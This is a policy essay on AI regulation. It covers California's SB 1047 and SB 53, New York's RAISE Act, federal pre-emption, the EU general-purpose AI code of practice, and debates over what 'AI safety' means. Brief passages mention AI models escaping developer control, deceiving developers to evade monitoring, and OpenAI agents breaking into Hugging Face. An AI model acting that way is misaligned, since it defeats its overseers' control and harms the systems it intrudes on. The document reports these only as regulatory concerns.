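In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which turned several of these proposals into legal duties. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to:

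- write a safety protocol before training, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or an attack on infrastructure, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor to check its compliance
- let employees report violations to the state

A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of covered models. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. The bill also included the plan for CalCompute that later became part of SB 53.

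If a model caused a death, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The bill's protection for whistleblowers had roots in both camps. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, said he had witnessed a breach of its safety protocols and believed that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction. He and other current and former AI company employees asked for better protection in June 2024. Google employees had spoken out in 2021, after the company fired the co-leads of its Ethical AI team. The same non-disclosure agreement can apply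 to someone who reports a biased product or a dangerous one. The big technology companies fought the bill's testing rules loudly but said little about the whistleblower clause.

### Supporters and opponents

Many people saw the fight as AI safety against Silicon Valley. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported SB-1047, while Meta, Google and the investors Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Wiener compared the two sides to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of supporters with links to effective altruism (EA).

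SB 1047 had supporters both inside and outside the AI safety camp. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, from the safety camp; Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI harms; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists as supporters the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the Iron Workers, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. None of these five is known for worrying about extinction. About 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill, citing severe risks such as access to biological weapons (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024)).

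Some supporters mainly wanted to hold large companies responsible. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that the companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech". After the bill failed, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a rich industry that wanted to keep its profits. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, said AI tools were already threatening democracy, civil rights and the environment, and might cause other catastrophic harms. The coalition was what Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy without agreeing on the underlying reasons.

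Opponents of the bill made some of the ethics camp's arguments. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, wrote that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", in a letter quoted by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and open-source developers while failing to address real problems. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman he would prefer rules against non-consensual deepfake pornography.

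Wiener replied that other bills in the same session dealt with deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and that "You can't do everything in one bill." This was reasonable, since nothing in SB 1047 prevented the legislature from passing those bills too. But it did not address Li's separate worry about open-source models, whose developers can't control what other people do with them.

Several people did not fit either side. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face approved of making developers more accountable, but thought the bill ignored the charities, public bodies and research coalitions that might also train large models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, said in June 2024 that such regulation was premature, but after amendments his company decided the bill was good on balance. *Open Letter*, signed by 228 people including the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph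 Gonzalez, asked for a veto and for regulation "grounded in evidence".

The groups also disagreed about what "safety" meant. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared SB 1047 with Alondra Nelson's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which counts discrimination as a safety problem. A hiring model that unfairly rejects women but can't help anyone build a weapon could pass the bill's tests and fail the Blueprint's. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on a definition. This helps explain how the coalition formed, but the bill had to use one definition, and it used the safety camp's.

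### Newsom's veto

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that training cost and computing power were poor measures of a model's danger, because smaller, specialised models might be just as harmful. He added that the bill made no distinction based on whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

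Ethics researchers had been making the point about settings for years, and Vallor and Luger based their criticism of Britain's plans on it. But Newsom didn't reject the safety camp's concern. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on evidence, and pointed to the US AI Safety Institute's work on national-security risks.

Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These criticisms can be consistent, since a law can burden harmless uses of large models while ignoring harmful uses of small ones. A law based on how people use AI would have been the obvious remedy, but Newsom next commissioned a report mainly about frontier models.

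### The California Report

Newsom chose three people to lead the work: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 23 authors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. Raji was one of the writers, and Gonzalez, who had asked for the veto, was a senior adviser. The reviewers of the draft included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, along with Stoica, Brundage, Helen Toner and Markus Anderljung.

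The group was therefore balanced between supporters and opponents of SB 1047, but much less balanced by occupation. Most of the authors and named reviewers were academics, and none came from the unions and women's groups that had campaigned for the bill. The report also had a narrow scope, leaving out AI's effects on work and the environmental impact of data centres.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. They reviewed research on AI and studied how governments had handled the early internet, consumer products and energy. They published a draft in March 2025, asked for comments and released the final version on 17 June. They concluded from the history of tobacco that companies should have to disclose what they know about their products' risks.

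Bommasani and colleagues also had to decide what counts as evidence, which the two camps tend to judge differently. They accepted predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harms, and acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. This allowed people with very different estimates to recommend measures that would produce more information.

The report emphasised transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of adverse events (harms or problems discovered once a model is in use), rather than SB 1047's tests and limits on release. Raji's earlier work on audits had already dealt with most of these measures. The change was partly a retreat from stricter regulation, but it also brought the policy closer to the ethics camp's work on audits.

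### From the report to SB 53

Wiener used the report to write a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)). The law kept the outline of the report's recommendations, but legislators weakened several of them in September to satisfy opponents:

| Subject | Bommasani and colleagues' recommendation | SB 53 |
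|---|---|---|
| Scope | Choose thresholds that suit the aim, and be wary of ones based on a developer's size | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Transparency | Disclose data sources, safety practices, tests and effects after release | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model |
| Outside evaluation | Verify companies' claims independently and protect evaluators from legal action | Say how outside evaluators were used; no required audit |
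| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting good-faith reports on a broad range of risks | Protect employees who work on critical safety risks, but not contractors |
| Incidents | Require reports from developers and accept them from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent; the public may report too |
| Updates | Be able to change both the thresholds and what they measure | The state technology department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |

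Incident reporting survived best and outside evaluation worst. An earlier version of the bill had required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The Assembly committee pointed out that dropping contractors from the whistleblower clause left outside auditors and red-teamers unprotected. These are the people most likely to find a fault without depending on the company for their careers.

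The law requires large developers to follow their own published plans but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to find violations through media reports, whistleblowers' tips and its attorney general's suspicions.

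More than 50 organisations registered their support, from Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute to the California Federation of Labor Unions, Oakland Privacy and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were not on the list, though that does not mean they opposed the bill. Industry groups that wanted more changes argued against the bill by quoting the report's warning that small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done.

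Anthropic supported SB 53. It said that it and several competitors already did most of what the law required, and that a legal duty would stop them from cutting back under competitive pressure. In January 2026, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that starting with transparency is sensible if there is time to pass stricter rules later, but that Amodei's own forecast left very little. He expected powerful AI within a year or two, and it had taken almost three years from ChatGPT's launch to pass even a light transparency law.

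New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with lower fines that December.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

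Because the definition requires a "single incident", it would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different towns over a year, even though the total is above 50. If a model wrongly rejects 100,000 applications for housing benefit, the harm may be enormous, but it involves neither a listed act nor the required deaths or property damage. Discrimination, invasion of privacy, job losses and pollution from data centres are also outside the definition unless they form part of a qualifying disaster. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include many of the military uses that Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues at AI Now have criticised.

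Some of the law's requirements do not depend on so many deaths. Developers must also report a loss of control that kills or injures anyone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. A loss of control alone, without death or injury, does not have to be reported, which is consistent with California officials' view that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold.

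The ethics camp made some gains in SB 53. The consortium that plans CalCompute must have 14 members, including three from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. California also has separate laws on several of the harms that SB 53 omits. But a company can comply fully with SB 53, the state's best-known AI law, without checking its model for bias.

### The 2025 moratorium

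A federal proposal nearly blocked SB 53. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. The provision threatened California's plans to regulate frontier models as well as laws on biased hiring, deepfakes and children's use of chatbots, so both camps had something to lose.

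Civil-rights groups, unions, children's advocates, AI safety organisations, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and a number of Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Amodei also argued against it. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and performers' likenesses, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

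The vote makes the agreement look broader than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clearly going to fail, and many senators who wanted a national standard disliked a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them. Opponents also didn't have to agree on which state laws were worth keeping, so a campaigner against face recognition and a researcher who feared engineered viruses could ask for the same vote.

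### Pre-emption in late 2026

The Trump administration then tried to pre-empt state AI laws (block or override them through federal action) without Congress, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement that laws like Colorado's could be invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC could override state law.

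In 2024, Colorado passed the kind of law the ethics camp favored, requiring developers and users of AI to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. California's law on catastrophic risk was still in force.

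Congress has threatened the two camps' laws in different ways. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Many safety researchers had wanted audits of frontier developers since 2023, so the draft offered the safety side more than the ethics side.

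Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would preserve general laws, protections for children and rules for organisations that use AI. A state could therefore still regulate an employer's use of a hiring tool, but it would lose much of its freedom to demand more from the tool's developer.

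On 19 November Trahan proposed a "floor", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. A court or agency would have to decide which law was stronger. It could easily tell that reporting an incident within 72 hours is more protective than reporting it within 15 days. But to compare a law that demands thorough audits for weapons risks with one that demands simple audits covering discrimination too, it would need some view of which harms matter.

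As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these proposals. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that this could lead to a federal standard but would not end the differences between states.

In California, the two camps have done more than oppose bills together. Safety groups, unions and economic campaigners jointly promoted two bills, and one became law. But that law mainly regulates the harms the safety camp fears most, and its supporters left discrimination to other bills. In Washington, the partners have defended the states' right to legislate but have not produced a shared federal bill of comparable prominence. The usual labels have also changed there. Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) described AI policy as splitting into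 "accelerationist" and "safetyist" sides. This division puts a union that wants audits and a researcher who fears extinction on the same safetyist side, even if they disagree about what an auditor should look for.

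## How did the EU code of practice rank rights harms against catastrophic risks?

California's legislators passed a law on catastrophic risk and left discrimination to other bills. The European Union's AI Act covers both, so the experts who wrote the code of practice detailing its rules for the largest models had to decide how much attention to give each. Their early drafts ranked discrimination higher than the final code did, which was published on 10 July 2025.

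### Why companies sign a voluntary code

Article 53 of the Act requires all companies that provide general-purpose models to document their models and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has systemic risk.

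The articles are short, and the code explains in detail how to comply with them. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to convince the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that it complies.

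The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. Since most of the leading Western developers have signed, a risk that the code requires them to assess will probably get a test, a budget and a responsible executive at each of them, while a risk that it only mentions may get none of these.

### The thirteen drafters

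The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. Over 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336.

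The experts had mixed backgrounds. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament known for her work on digital rights, chaired the governance group, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of her vice-chairs. Two law professors, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, helped lead the group on transparency and copyright, as did Rishi Bommasani, who was working on the California Report at about the same time. Both law professors were in the only group that didn't deal with systemic risk, although all 13 experts presented the drafts together.

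### Discrimination leaves the main list

The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* summarises. The list changed in each of the next two drafts:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
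| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list, if illegal | Secondary list | Secondary list |

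The December text, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the discrimination risk most fully. In one of its two examples, organisations widely use a model for high-stakes automated decisions, and it discriminates illegally against large numbers of people. In the other, companies build products on a biased model and pass the bias on to their customers. The category covered a model's own tendencies and excluded intentional misuse, such as an employer setting out to discriminate.

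Privacy and surveillance were already on a secondary list in December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to that list, under the heading "Other types of risks for potential consideration". The list also included free expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

### What a developer has to do

The final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory with a model in the top category to treat the four risks on the main list as systemic. For other risks, the company lists those that could be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and then decides which are systemic.

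Companies consider rights in the first step. The chapter names five broad types of risk, including "Risks to fundamental rights", and gives examples that include non-discrimination and privacy. Companies "will draw upon" these examples "when compiling the list". This is firmer than the March draft's "potential consideration", because a company can't skip the subject. But it can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

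To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model. Suppose thousands of recruitment firms use a model that gives lower scores to CVs with names common in one ethnic group. The bias would spread at scale and could have a significant impact. But a much weaker model might have the same bias, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced abilities and drop it at the third step.

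A developer that keeps discrimination on its list has more freedom in how to judge it. For each of the four main risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. This has a technical justification, because discriminatory bias is a tendency rather than an ability, and a model doesn't necessarily become more biased as it becomes more capable.

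The chapter's rules on serious incidents also cover rights. A company has 15 days to report that its model led to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company may therefore have to report discrimination after it happens even if it never had to assess the risk in advance.

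### What civil-society groups objected to

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected even to the first draft, which had discrimination on the main list. CDT (2024) complained that the drafters had favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights for which there was already evidence. The ethics camp usually makes this complaint, and it would have applied more strongly to the final text.

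After the March draft, civil-society groups taking part in the process pointed out in a joint letter that the commitment on outside assessment covered only systemic risks that providers had identified themselves (5Rights Foundation, *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants*, 2025). If a company decided that discrimination wasn't a systemic risk, no outsider would have to check its model for it. The groups also feared that the code would be a poor basis for future technical standards because it mentioned rights only for information.

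The letter's last point was awkward for Bengio, who had also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. The groups argued that the draft departed from that report, which accepts that general-purpose AI poses risks to fundamental rights. The two documents could reasonably differ, because a scientific review can cover every risk that researchers have studied, whereas a code has to specify which ones a company must spend money on. But the difference does show that the state of the science did not require the drafters to use the shorter list.

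The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the four working groups, objected too, warning in its comments that the draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face regretted that the drafters had kept two of the systemic risk categories it considered most problematic while reducing transparency, which worried smaller organisations.

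These groups had access to the drafters but lost the argument over the list. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, praised the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) and thanked them for a workshop with civil society.

### The drafters' reasons

The drafters gave two reasons in March. The first was that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Helping to design a pathogen fits this definition better than discrimination does, because weaker models can't help design a pathogen, while even simple software can discriminate.

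CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this a narrow interpretation and cited Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own. CDT's case is stronger if it rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which names fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm, so the legislators presumably had some risk to rights in mind. Greater capability could also increase a model's risk of discrimination, if employers and welfare offices trust it with decisions they would not have given a weaker one.

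The drafters' wording left room for that argument, but they didn't encourage it. In a statement on the final chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to make clear that the duties applied only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly trying to keep the rules to between 5 and 15 companies as more models crossed the compute threshold. But if the Commission took the advice literally, those companies could also more easily drop discrimination as a risk.

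Their second reason was that other laws were better suited to handling some of the risks they had removed, though they still considered those risks serious. They mentioned the Act's chapters on AI systems, the EU's data-protection law and its rules for online platforms. This division is sensible if the other laws work. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover recruitment tools, so they would deal with the CV example much more directly than a code for model developers would.

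But amendments to the Act have since postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Data-protection law still applies in the meantime. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. That ban, in another part of the Act, gives stronger protection against those two harms than a place on the main list would have.

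Measurement mattered less to the change than one might expect. In December the drafters published the practical tests they had used to choose risks, including whether a risk could be "meaningfully assessed at the level of model providers". Discrimination was on the main list at the time, so they evidently thought it passed. In March they deleted the tests because these might change and could depend on a company's circumstances. They did not claim discrimination was too hard to measure. Testing a model on CVs with altered names is arguably easier than estimating the chance of losing control of it, although the test would not cover what other companies later build with the model.

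### Transparency and copyright

The other two chapters also cover smaller models, and they apply without anyone having to show that a harm is systemic. The transparency chapter comes with a standard form for companies to document their models. Under the March draft, this information was for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, so CAIDP complained that the public would learn very little. A recruitment firm could still use it to look for the source of a bias in its own product. Many open-source models are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk.

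The copyright chapter commits companies to a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The first draft, for example, required them to obey website owners' instructions to automated crawlers and avoid crawling piracy sites. Companies therefore have a definite duty to writers and artists, but only have to consider the risk of discrimination. Much of this difference comes from the Act. Article 53 names copyright, so the drafters only had to work out how companies should comply, but Article 55 refers to systemic risks, and the drafters had to decide which risks those were.

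xAI signed the safety chapter and neither of the others, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. A company that objected to all regulation would hardly have chosen the chapter with the most demanding tests. Its choice suggests that, for some developers at least, disclosing information and respecting copyright are harder to accept than assessing catastrophic risk.

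### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, it must wait until August 2027, according to its announcement of the code.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

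The Commission unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, the safety chapter's drafters had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and cited Britain's AISI as an example of how to recruit them. A small unit has to choose what to examine first, and events in the summer of 2026 pointed towards hacking. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

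The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, companies that build on other companies' models, and complaints from the public. A civil-rights group could file a complaint if it thought a developer had wrongly dismissed the risk of discrimination. The office can also act without a complaint, since signatories must consider relevant information from it or from the Act's scientific panel when they compile their lists of risks.

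Outsiders will find it hard to tell how seriously a signatory has taken rights. In July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Under the code, assessing discrimination as a systemic risk requires scenarios of how the harm could happen, an estimate of its probability and severity, and a reasoned decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Neither an explanation like OpenAI's nor a score on a bias benchmark amounts to such an assessment.

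A company also has to publish only a summary of its report on a model, and only "insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". If the summary doesn't mention discrimination, the public can't tell how thoroughly the company studied that risk. The AI Office can better judge this because it sees the full report, which must describe how the company identified risks.

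## Can a policy researcher belong to neither camp?

The drafters of Europe's code and California's law had to rank harms, and both rankings suited the safety camp better than the ethics camp. Researchers who aren't drafting rules can question the ranking. Some have argued that "safety" should cover the concerns of both camps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, began instead by asking how quickly AI can change society.

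### A broader meaning of "safety"

In July 2023, while Britain was planning its AI summit, Alondra Nelson and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harms from existing products. They argued that AI safety's mostly technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

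Their argument applies to catastrophes as much as to bias. Even if engineers build a system that always does what its operator wants, the operator may be a company that skips tests to beat a rival, or a government that wants to track its critics. Someone has to study who gives the system its instructions and who can stop them. Engineers are still necessary, because a regulator who understood the company perfectly would still need to know whether its model could deceive its testers.

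Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting along these lines in November 2023, where safety researchers met people who work on fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, including the safety researchers David Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, later set out a joint research programme in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2025). They proposed asking a wide range of people about a powerful system's fairness and safety before its release, supporting whistleblowers, and studying AI accidents in their social setting.

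Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher who also worked on that agenda, argued for changing the definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. They say many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice often use one of two narrower ones. One limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

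Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it would lead to less harm. They argue that the catastrophic definition fails the first test because most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models, whose results also apply to ordinary harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. The engineering definition is also too narrow, because it excludes philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power and proposals to license large training runs.

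For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition. The community with the broad definition chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, while the other two rule out some useful projects in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the catastrophic definition encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, but only the team that linked its results to future superhuman systems would get credit for safety research.

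They recommend that both kinds of researcher publish in the same places, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders consider work that never mentions catastrophe.

### Does a broad definition set priorities?

If "safety" covers every harm, funders and regulators can no longer use the word to decide what to do first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't.

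That reply assumes people can compare the projects. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. The first would save about 5,000 people from wrongly losing welfare benefits. The second would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people on Earth. If it reduces the chance by one in a million, it prevents 8,000 deaths on average, and most people would choose it. If it reduces the chance by one in a billion, it prevents eight, and many would prefer the first project. Nobody can measure the actual reduction. Two people with different estimates would therefore still disagree about which project to fund after adopting the same definition, even though a community that always picked the best project would do better than one that had ruled some out.

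Britain's AI institute and the EU's code both initially included discrimination among the harms they covered, then later dropped or demoted it. A broad definition can bring researchers from both camps together, but it doesn't guarantee either camp lasting funding.

People can also use the word "safety" in ways that neither camp intended. Wang points out that those who present AI as a new cold war can describe controls on advanced chips as a safety measure.

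### Chen's objection

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected to putting AI policy under "safety" at all. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) responded to a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave during the Bletchley summit. She said governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended much the same definition. Chen thought Harris's definition was clever politics, but feared that it would limit the solutions people could ask for.

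He based this on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined their right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made violence that followed the rules look legitimate. Reformers focused on improving police procedures, and the system they improved went on to imprison far more people. Chen feared that campaigners who accepted "safe AI" would likewise end up overseeing audits, evaluations and reports, and would find it harder to challenge constant data collection or the use of AI to weaken workers.

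Adding more harms to the definition of AI safety doesn't answer Chen, because he was worried about the remedies. If software recorded every keystroke in an office accurately and treated all employees alike, an auditor looking for errors and bias would find nothing wrong, but the staff might still want their employer to remove it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count private concentration of power as a harm. But to show that their definition isn't trivially broad, they also say that many questions about power and legitimacy, the ones Chen wanted to keep open, don't fit the language of harm reduction and fall outside AI safety.

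His historical comparison is weaker evidence that the word "safety" causes the narrowing. Legislators may prefer audits and reporting duties because they are easier to pass than limits on data collection. His own organisation, Data & Society, still uses the word in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list that puts Lazar and Nelson's article first.

### From AI hype to "normal technology"

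Narayanan and Kapoor became known for *AI Snake Oil*, their project criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In one study they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, so that officials or companies can make decisions about them. Ethics researchers study many of the same systems. After their next essay became the most influential work either had done, they renamed their newsletter and turned from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. They described this change in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

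The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published that essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, on 15 April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a scientific breakthrough. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent.

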